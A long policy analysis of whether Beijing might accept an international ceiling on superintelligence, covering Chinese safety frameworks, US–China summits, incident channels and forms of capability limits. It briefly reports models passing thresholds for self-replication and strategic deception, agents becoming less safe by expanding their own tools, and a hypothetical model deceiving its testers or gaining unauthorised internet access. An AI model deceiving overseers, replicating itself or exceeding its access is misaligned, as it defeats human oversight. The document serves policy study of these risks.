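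The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the research group Concordia AI published a more systematic approach, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, in July 2025. It sets two thresholds for each serious risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a more restricted release. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and crossing it calls for suspending deployment, development or both. One of the risks is uncontrolled autonomous AI research, meaning AI that carries out AI development outside effective human control. The framework is voluntary, but it calls for a halt in response to a danger that the government's own guidance only describes.

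The laboratory tested a range of Chinese and American models against these lines and published the results the same month. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for autonomous AI research or cyberattacks. Some reasoning models passed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception, and most models passed it for persuading and manipulating people. These models are now more than a year old, and the result for AI research predates every experiment in the table above, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 or M2.7 would also stay below the yellow line. A later edition of the tests, in early 2026, paid particular attention to "mis-evolution", in which agents become less safe as they expand their own memory and tools. Testing for this is more relevant to DeepSeek's self-replacing plug-ins than testing whether a model can do a researcher's job.

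Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory also helped to write the September paper *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which presents the automation of AI research as a source of competitive advantage. The paper conflicts with the framework less than it seems to, because it calls for verified test environments to establish that each update is safe and beneficial before deployment. But it treats the top of its scale as a goal, while the framework treats it as a point where a developer may have to stop.

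Companies have occasionally slowed down. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, planning to publish them roughly two weeks after launch (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026)). A short delay gives defenders a little time to repair their systems, but nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them. Any agreement that depended on shutting down a dangerous model would therefore have to apply before the weights were released.

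The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, graded by a panel of independent experts, gave Z.ai and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D-minus. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C-plus and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta and xAI did no better than a D. No company in either country received more than a D for its plans to control AI at least as capable as people. The index depends heavily on what companies publish, and Chinese companies file many of their safety assessments with regulators instead of publishing them. The grades may therefore understate what they do, although a company with a good plan for stopping a runaway model would have little reason to hide it. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

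### How far behind the Americans

Epoch AI, an American research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index of general AI capability. In January 2026 it found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had reached the same level an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. The index covers skills such as mathematics, programming and general reasoning, but doesn't directly measure whether a model can do AI research.

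Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities and the strength of their safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it used outside data to estimate the gap between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones at roughly four to eight months. This only indirectly measures the gap between China and the United States. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, but American companies release open models too, and some Chinese models are closed.

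Both estimates are older than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, Moonshot's and Z.ai's strongest models of summer 2026. In September Erich Grunewald, of the American Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, still put American companies "several months ahead". He also told the South China Morning Post, in the report that CNA republished, that Chinese researchers were very good at getting performance from scarce hardware. His estimate is a judgement, not a measurement, but it agrees with both earlier figures. With a lag that short, Chinese laboratories could be well past the Americans' starting level by the end of a two-year treaty negotiation.

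All of these comparisons concern models that outsiders can use. Interconnects considers it "very, very likely" that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better models inside their laboratories than Z.ai and Moonshot do. Those internal models would do the AI research, so the gap in self-improvement could be wider than the gap between products. A negotiator in Beijing could not measure the gap in self-improvement without access to American laboratories.

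## What Beijing has agreed to and refused in diplomacy

Since 2023 China has signed general statements about AI risk, accepted one narrow restriction concerning nuclear weapons, and agreed that Beijing and Washington should warn each other of serious AI incidents. It has not joined several texts that went further. No published agreement gives either government access to the other's laboratories. The two governments often publish different accounts of the same meeting, so the reliability of a claim about what they agreed depends on the text it cites.

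### Early commitments

Zhang Jun made his "stop button" remark in July 2023, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI. He offered principles but did not propose a treaty. In the same speech he accused unnamed developed countries of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technology to preserve their own dominance. Chinese diplomats have continued to combine calls for human control of AI with objections to American control over China's access to it.

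In November 2023 China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They promised to identify shared risks and develop their own policies in response, but the declaration didn't require them to regulate laboratories. China was absent on the second day, when a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies on state testing of new models. British ministers had suggested beforehand that some sessions might not suit China, so its absence doesn't show that Beijing refused to take part.

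The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, is better evidence of reluctance. In a joint statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to work out thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. Their examples included a model that could evade human oversight, or replicate and adapt without explicit human approval. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement, although Zhipu signed the separate company commitments. The statement was voluntary and set no thresholds, but signing it would have committed China to discussing limits defined by what a model can do. China's reasons for not signing are unclear.

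A week before Seoul, American and Chinese officials had held their first government talks on AI, in Geneva. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks six months earlier. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by the head of the Foreign Ministry's North America department, protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

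Biden and Xi reached one agreement, in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published it. In May 2024, American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to make this commitment, as Britain, France and the United States already had. Beijing agreed even though it had suspended arms control talks with Washington in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

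The commitment covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons but not the AI that might analyse radar data or recommend targets beforehand, and neither side can check whether the other is complying. It was easy to make because neither leader wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. Its value for later negotiations is as a precedent for the two governments accepting a restriction on AI when it applies equally to both and neither has to give up anything it wants.

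China has also proposed a restriction that mentions self-improvement. In 2018 it told a UN group of experts that it favoured banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defined these as weapons that are lethal, operate without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that expand their abilities beyond human expectations. Few weapons that a military would want meet all five conditions, so the ban would have constrained China very little. But the proposal shows that Chinese diplomats were willing to treat uncontrolled self-improvement as part of what makes a weapon unacceptable.

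### The reply to Amodei

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, forced Beijing to respond to the idea of a slowdown. Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that this work should proceed "very carefully, if at all". He proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Amodei said companies would not have to halt training, so his plan would have limited how fast AI developed but not how advanced it could become.

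The terms for China were much less attractive. Amodei called the prospect of China taking the lead in AI a "grave danger" (The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026, an Associated Press story). He also conceded that global pacing would require China's cooperation. Besides keeping the chip controls, he wanted restrictions on chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He said one advantage of a coordinated slowdown was that it would not sacrifice the American lead. China would therefore have been joining an arrangement designed by others and aimed at keeping it in second place.

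Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* words the first phrase as a warning against spreading threat narratives, provoking confrontation and malicious competition.

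The journalist had asked about both the executives' call to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. In either translation, Guo condemned hostility towards China and did not mention the speed of development. His call for "open and inclusive development" is only weak evidence that he opposed a slowdown, because Chinese diplomats also use this stock phrase when no slowdown is under discussion. Guo therefore rejected Amodei's description of China and, by implication, the export controls that Amodei based on it, but his reply doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a proposed slowdown on equal terms. The next day Guo called for prompt measures to stop AI getting out of control, so the ministry was not dismissing the danger itself.

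Analysts the Guardian interviewed that week drew a similar distinction, according to the Greek news site Enikos. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was certainly not receptive to a slowdown on American companies' terms. He thought Beijing saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in the American advantage and did not want to risk its progress in closing the gap. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume, and pointed to the new safety framework's treatment of autonomous agents and self-improving systems.

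Su's second point is the harder one to resolve in an agreement. Better terms could solve the problem if Beijing objects only to American terms, but even an equal freeze would be unacceptable if it objects to anything that stops it catching up. The common ground Wagner describes concerns the danger, and two governments can agree about a danger while disagreeing about who should bear the burden of avoiding it. The Global Times editorial on the essay shows how quickly that disagreement can overwhelm the shared concern. It called the essay "packed with containment provisions" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI, The Korea Times reports.

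Guo was also answering a company executive, because the US government had not proposed a mutual slowdown that a Chinese official could accept. The day after the essay appeared, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said, "whoever wins AI, wins." Later that week he called the fear that AI could cause human extinction a fraud, according to Enikos.

In November Amodei described his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He separately proposed American legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is closer to a ceiling than anything in his first essay. The ministry's September reply came before this proposal.

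### Washington, September 2026

China and the United States had been preparing to talk about AI since the spring. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi announced new channels for consultation, though specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much these would achieve. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters first reported on 21 July that the two sides planned an AI dialogue, and Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. In September the two sides discussed AI during their trade consultations before the summit, and Xinhua called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

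The Washington summit of 23 to 25 September produced two AI agreements. The first was to continue the talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). The second was to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Both governments announced it on 26 September, along with faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

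Beijing's wording suggests that it saw the talks as a way to cooperate on AI and prevent people from misusing it. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that the presidents agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue mechanisms and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". It reports that they also said the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, which sounds like a complaint about export controls. Xi made his point about human control to Trump at the same summit, but the joint commitment in this account doesn't include it, or any commitment to slow down or stop any kind of research.

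The incident channel is the most practical item in the record, though published descriptions of it give little detail. The American broadcaster VOA asked specialists how it might work. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

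Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

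Her first category matters most for self-improving AI, and a government would find it the hardest to report. China already has part of the domestic system. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. But if a model deceived its testers in a laboratory and damaged nothing, that might not count as a cybersecurity incident. Reporting it to Washington would also reveal that a Chinese company had built a model capable of such deception. Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

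He also thought it could stay useful in periods of high tension. Past experience gives some reason to doubt this. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI incident could easily begin in similar circumstances, with each side suspecting the other of a deliberate attack.

Descriptions of the channel still varied in November. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. After the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation remained unclear. On the most cautious reading, which fits all the evidence, both governments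 have decided to build a channel, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Besides the alert line, Bessent expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", and he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Exchanging test methods would be a modest but useful step, because two governments that test models differently can't easily agree on which models are dangerous.

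Xi and Trump met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The three public accounts of what they agreed on AI differ in substance.

In the Chinese readout, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control", CNA reports. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says the ministry also recorded Trump as calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", but did not describe any specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on. The ministry did not present either call as a joint commitment.

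Trump's account goes further. Besides claiming agreement on "some joint guardrails", he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate AI regulations for safety and would work together on them. But on the day of the meeting, he told the summit's leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The statements are compatible, since a bilateral understanding is not a global rule, but they would leave a Chinese official unsure what the guardrails were.

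Bessent gave the most specific version in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with "super intelligence", and that it should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If Beijing confirmed this, it would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all major military actions. The accounts of the Chinese readout in CNA, The Straits Times and EconoTimes don't include such a commitment. The phrase "always under human control" is compatible with one, but it is broad enough to fit almost any other position too.

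Even Bessent's version would restrict the use of AI but not its development. He said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this account, Washington wants rules for how armies use AI while both countries build the most powerful systems they can. Beijing has published nothing that contradicts that arrangement.

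Whether the dialogue's November round took place as a separate meeting is unconfirmed. VOA had reported that officials expected it around or during the Shenzhen summit. Afterwards, neither CNA nor The Straits Times mentioned a session of the dialogue, a list of delegates or an exchange of testing methods, although both described in some detail a 13 November video meeting of the new US–China Board of Trade. The leaders' conversation may have been all that happened. If officials did meet, neither government seems to have thought the results worth publicising.

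Before the summit, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks. By that standard, the Shenzhen summit was a partial success. But Guo Shan, a partner at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably shrunk, because a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had exposed divisions in the Trump administration. Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to", she said. The Chinese readout did not mention the new American chip rule, so Xi was evidently willing to keep AI safety separate from the chip dispute, at least for that meeting.

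The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, told The Straits Times that a key test would be whether earlier agreements became working arrangements. For AI, the first sign would be each government naming an office responsible for the incident channel.

### Where Beijing would rather negotiate

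Beijing officially prefers wider forums. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries" and should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). This fits the position the Chinese delegation took in Geneva. Each country has one vote at the UN, and many of the votes belong to developing countries that want access to AI more than limits on it. China's July 2024 resolution called for helping those countries build AI capacity. The United States co-sponsored it, as China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March.

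The General Assembly has since created an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. These can inform governments but cannot give orders to laboratories. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, while China supports the UN process and has hosted some of it. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's AI coordinator, spoke at a UN dialogue on AI and human development in Xi'an, which the UN's deputy secretary-general also attended (Sun (2026), in *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo*).

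China has also founded its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement in July 2026. That month Xi called for a "symphony of global cooperation" in his speech at the World AI Conference (Ng and Chan 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the conference, mainly from the Global South, though the organisation's membership may differ.

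When Li proposed the organisation, the ministry gave it three purposes: cooperation on innovation, closing the gap between countries with and without AI, and joint governance. The first two concern spreading the technology. Sun Xiaobo likewise described China's work in July as implementing Xi's 2023 initiative and the 2025 action plan, and building a platform for exchange around the Shanghai conference (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026)). Such an organisation could help its members write common standards for ordinary AI. It is a poor place to negotiate a limit on superintelligence as long as the United States stays outside, because China would be the only member with much to give up.

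The choice of forum therefore affects what kind of agreement is possible. The UN includes everybody but moves slowly, and Washington distrusts it. China's own organisation gives Beijing influence but does not include the United States, the country whose restraint Beijing most needs. The bilateral dialogue includes the two governments that matter most but has so far produced the vaguest language. Beijing may find this tolerable, since it can support global governance in principle without responding to a detailed proposal.

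### What China has answered so far

None of the proposals below that China has accepted limits how capable an AI system may become or how far it may improve itself. The nuclear statement limits a use of AI, and the incident channel would operate only after something had gone wrong. The Seoul ministers' statement came closest to addressing capability limits, but China did not sign it. China has not publicly refused a limit on superintelligence, because no government has formally proposed one to it.

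| Proposal | Proposed by | China's answer | Does it bind China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, 2018 | China, narrowly defined | Its own proposal | No treaty followed |
| Ability to press a "stop button", July 2023 | China, at the Security Council | Its own statement | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | Signed | No |
| Government talks in Geneva, May 2024 | Biden and Xi | Attended; no joint statement | No |
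| Work on thresholds for severe risks, May 2024 | Britain and South Korea, at Seoul | Took part in the summit, did not sign | No |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, November 2024 | United States | Agreed | Politically, without verification |
| Slower frontier development with chip controls on China, September 2026 | Amodei | Condemned "fear-mongering"; did not answer on speed | No |
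| Dialogue on AI, September 2026 | Both governments | Agreed | To further talks only |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | Agreed; details unpublished | No published obligations |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's account | Published only Xi's general call for human control | No known text |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's account | Unconfirmed | No known text |
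| World AI Cooperation Organization, founded July 2026 | China | Its own proposal | Membership; no reported limit on AI |

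## Could Beijing accept a ceiling that leaves commercial AI free?

No government has asked Beijing to accept a limit on superintelligence, so any forecast of its answer is an inference from what Chinese officials and experts have said about other proposals. Much would depend on the kind of limit, because ceilings could range from barely affecting ordinary software to restricting it heavily. China would also lose far more from a ceiling that froze every country at its current level than from one that let it catch up first.

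### Four kinds of ceiling

A ban on superintelligence is the simplest ceiling to state. It would forbid one kind of system, as the signatories of the October 2025 statement asked, and leave everything below that level legal. But a laboratory might not discover that it had crossed the line until after it had trained the system. A workable ban would need a lower threshold that inspectors could measure, such as a model's ability to do a senior AI researcher's job, and negotiators would have to agree on how far below superintelligence to set it.

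A rule against unsupervised self-improvement would let people make models as strong as they liked, but no AI could design or train its successor without human approval. The red line that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in 2024 is close to this. Anthropic has begun a very mild version, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Both steps are voluntary, and 14 days is a short time to find out what a new model can do.

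A limit on training compute would cap the number of calculations in a single training run. Its big advantage is that inspectors can estimate this number before the run finishes, whereas they can test a model's abilities only after it has developed some. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though this triggers extra duties and does not ban the model. A fixed limit also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If engineers halve the computing needed for a given result every year, a model that needs eight times the limit today will fit under it in three years.

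Staged limits would hold developers at a threshold until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough for the next level, so the limit would rise only as fast as safety research allowed. OpenAI now favours this form.

### What Altman and Brockman proposed

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a ceiling on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before a developer passes each capability threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, one that always tries to do what people intend, because people might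 still lose control of a machine far beyond their understanding.

The two wrote that "we would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and they asked other leading developers to promise the same, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In 2023 they were much more doubtful that its development could be stopped. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that preventing its creation would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail, because the cost of building it was falling every year while the number of developers grew.

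OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in an essay on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next piece of text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece that came next. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and better predictors score lower. Perplexity is attractive, according to an article by the Chinese technology publication Synced, reprinted as HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線*, because it keeps registering progress in pre-training, while new models soon reach the limits of most other tests.

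Perplexity has two weaknesses as the basis of an agreement with China. Scores are comparable only if every laboratory uses the same hidden text, and a mostly English text would misjudge models trained largely on Chinese. Perplexity also measures the underlying model and misses much of what developers add afterwards. Z.ai's HarnessPro, for example, raised the pass rate on programming tasks without changing the model. A ceiling based on perplexity alone would therefore let Chinese companies keep improving their systems in a way they already do, which Beijing might welcome but Washington might not.

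Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or whether developers can reliably follow what a model is doing. Such criteria could put Chinese laboratories at a disadvantage. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, has a "looped Transformer" design meant to get more reasoning out of the same hardware, according to World Journal's *Nvidia晶片受限 中國AI往哪走？*. A model that repeats calculations internally may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make it harder to monitor. This is an inference from the type of design, and Z.ai has not published a test of it.

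Synced points out that OpenAI does not specify where the thresholds would lie, who would set them or who would check the safeguards. Giving American companies the job of setting thresholds and checking safeguards would conflict with a position the Chinese Foreign Ministry had already taken. On 15 September, in a fuller reply to Amodei's first essay, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone. He wanted a global framework with broad consensus and the United Nations as the main channel, Yicai reports.

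### The replies in Hong Kong

No Chinese ministry is known to have answered Altman and Brockman. The closest thing to a Chinese response came from experts at an AI governance forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in early December. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays the South China Morning Post's report on the forum.

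Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. But he said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

That exception matters more than the refusal, because it describes one kind of system to forbid and allows everything else. It comes close to the rule against unsupervised self-improvement, though Gao's wording would not cover a loop in which AI faithfully pursued its makers' goal of building a better AI. Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that a leading laboratory might not see beforehand that its model was about to exceed its limits. If so, a rule that applies only once a system has exceeded its design would come too late, and developers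 would need to stop some distance short of the limit.

Gong Ke, the head of a Chinese AI strategy institute, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He offered civil aviation as a model because its strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and he called for mandatory incident reporting. His comparison supports staged limits, perhaps more than he intended, because aviation regulators require manufacturers to prove that a new type of aircraft is safe before it carries passengers. Altman and Brockman want roughly the same from laboratories. The main difference is that an aircraft under test endangers few people, while a self-improving AI might be dangerous before its release.

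### The four forms against Beijing's demands

Chinese officials and commentators have made four demands that any ceiling would have to satisfy. The most general is equal terms. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry urged Washington to work towards a relationship based on "mutual respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The second is the right to develop, which Xi's 2023 initiative gives to every country. A People's Daily commentary in July made the related point that AI must never become "a technological monopoly that walls itself in", according to The Standard's *China's Xi to outline AI diplomacy vision at key Shanghai forum*. The third, made by commentators such as Zhang Xiaorong, is that no agreement should lock in the American lead. The fourth is the Party's control over AI, which officials seldom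 present to foreigners as a condition but which appears throughout China's domestic rules.

Every entry in the table is an inference. No Chinese official has publicly assessed any of these forms.

| Form of ceiling | Equal terms | Right to develop | No locked-in American lead | Party control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes, if it binds both countries | Yes, for almost all commercial AI | Yes, if the threshold is well above today's American level | Mixed: removes a system the Party might not control, but also one it might want to own |
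| Rule against unsupervised self-improvement | Yes, if outsiders can check American laboratories too | Mostly, though it could slow routine engineering | Partly: the leader could still advance with human researchers | Good, if a Chinese regulator grants the approvals |
| Limit on training compute | Yes on paper, though it binds the country with more chips first | Yes, since running models stays free | Yes, if China can get enough chips to reach the limit | Mixed: foreigners would learn how much computing China has |
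| Staged limits | Doubtful if American companies write the tests | Yes, below each threshold | Only if countries share their safeguards | Poor if foreigners judge Chinese safeguards |

The rule against unsupervised self-improvement suits Beijing best. It matches a red line that Chinese scientists have signed and the exception that Gao Wen made, and a Chinese regulator could decide what counts as approval. That discretion is also the main reason for others to distrust the rule, because a regulator eager for progress could approve everything.

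A ban on superintelligence would cost the Chinese economy the least, but Beijing would have to explicitly renounce a technology that the United States might then build in secret. Staged limits, as OpenAI has described them, look worst for China, mostly because of who would judge the safeguards. That objection would be much weaker if each government tested its own laboratories using a common method written by scientists from both countries.

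### The laggard's arithmetic

A ceiling's effect on the American lead depends on where it is set and when each country has to stop. Suppose China is behind by four months of American progress, which is towards the short end of the published estimates. If both countries stop today, the United States keeps that lead for as long as the agreement lasts. If both may continue up to a fixed level, American laboratories reach it first and have to wait. Chinese laboratories reach it four months later if they move at the same speed, which ends the American lead in capability.

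China may progress more slowly than the United States because it has fewer chips. Let *g* be China's present lag in months, *m* the number of months the United States needs to reach the ceiling, and *p* China's speed as a fraction of America's. When the United States reaches the ceiling, China is *g* + *m*(1 − *p*) months of progress behind and needs (*g* + *m*(1 − *p*)) ÷ *p* months to reach it. The table gives the result for several cases, using illustrative speeds because nobody has measured *p*.

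| China's speed compared with America's | Wait in months: lag of 4, ceiling at today's American level | Lag of 4, ceiling 12 months ahead | Lag of 7, ceiling 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 80 per cent | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 50 per cent | 8 | 20 | 26 |

Beijing would almost certainly refuse to freeze both countries at their present positions, because the treaty would make a temporary disadvantage permanent by forbidding China to catch up as it usually does. Kyle Chan of Brookings wrote in February, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, that Beijing assumes Chinese industry would quickly catch up even if the Americans reached AGI first, as it did in electric cars, smartphones and the internet.

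A common ceiling fits the same assumption fairly well, because China could keep catching up while the United States, for the first time, would have to stop. The table also shows why chip controls would dominate the negotiation. If China progressed at half the American speed, a ceiling a year ahead of the present American level would keep China behind for 20 months after the United States reached it. If the controls stopped Chinese progress altogether, China would never reach it. So a Chinese negotiator who expected the controls to last would prefer a ceiling just above the present American level to a distant one.

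Equally capable models would still not give countries equal power, because a country with several times as many chips could run several times as many copies of a model at the ceiling, and could exceed the ceiling faster if it decided to cheat. But the United States may be the country most likely to reject a common ceiling, because it would have to give up a lead that Trump and Bessent both treat as essential.

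Staged limits are more complicated, because their effect depends on whether Chinese laboratories can use American safeguards. Suppose American laboratories reach a threshold and spend six weeks proving that their safeguards work. If they then publish the method and China can use it at once, Chinese laboratories lose no time at the threshold, and a four-month lead shrinks to a little over two and a half. If every laboratory must repeat the six weeks of work, both countries lose the same time and the lead stays at four months. Sharing safety methods would therefore be a valuable concession to Beijing, and Washington could grant it without exporting chips.

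### Why Beijing might accept

The most favourable evidence is in a memo by MIRI, whose October 2026 edition lists 13 entries as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. Eight record statements or agreements by Chinese officials and state bodies, including Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". The other five concern scientists and the association they helped to found. The argument for a ceiling assumes, among other things, that Beijing regards loss of control as a real danger and wants to discuss it with other governments, and the memo supports both premises rather well.

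The eight official entries do not support the conclusion, because none of them mentions a limit on what AI may be able to do. MIRI seems to have become slightly more careful. In the July edition it introduced Xi's words in Shanghai as a warning that AI could escape human control, but in October it simply quoted him. Both editions omit his objection to "overstretching the national security concept", which a Chinese diplomat would probably raise as a condition of cooperation.

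MIRI could fairly answer that governments rarely announce a concession before anyone has asked for it. China accepted human control over nuclear launch decisions only after American officials had publicly urged it to. MIRI also quotes Zeng Yi, who said at Senator Sanders's meeting that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, and no practical way to do it. If he is right, a ceiling made up of staged limits would in effect be a ban, because no developer could pass the last stage, and Beijing could agree to it without declaring that it opposed superintelligence.

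The second argument for acceptance is economic. Gong Ke said at a panel in January 2026 that AI Plus was about diffusion and adoption, not developing AGI, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026). Analysts at Morgan Stanley expect policymakers to focus more on robots, manufacturing and logistics. World Journal reports that these need cheap, fast computing to run models, but not necessarily the most advanced chips or models with trillions of parameters. A ceiling on frontier training would leave most of these uses unaffected.

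But a government can want factory robots now and still want the option of more powerful AI later. Xi said in January that AI was an "epoch-making" transformation on the scale of the steam engine, and few governments would have agreed in advance to limit the power of steam engines. The economic argument shows that a ceiling would cost China little in the next few years, but Beijing would also weigh what it might give up in the 2030s, which nobody can estimate.

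The Party's fear of losing control gives it a non-economic motive to accept a ceiling. Li Qiang told the "Summer Davos" meeting in Dalian in June 2026 that the world faced "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026). Li heads the State Council, so his words matter more in practice than a scientist's. He warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace and asked for it to move faster, but he did not ask for technology to slow down.

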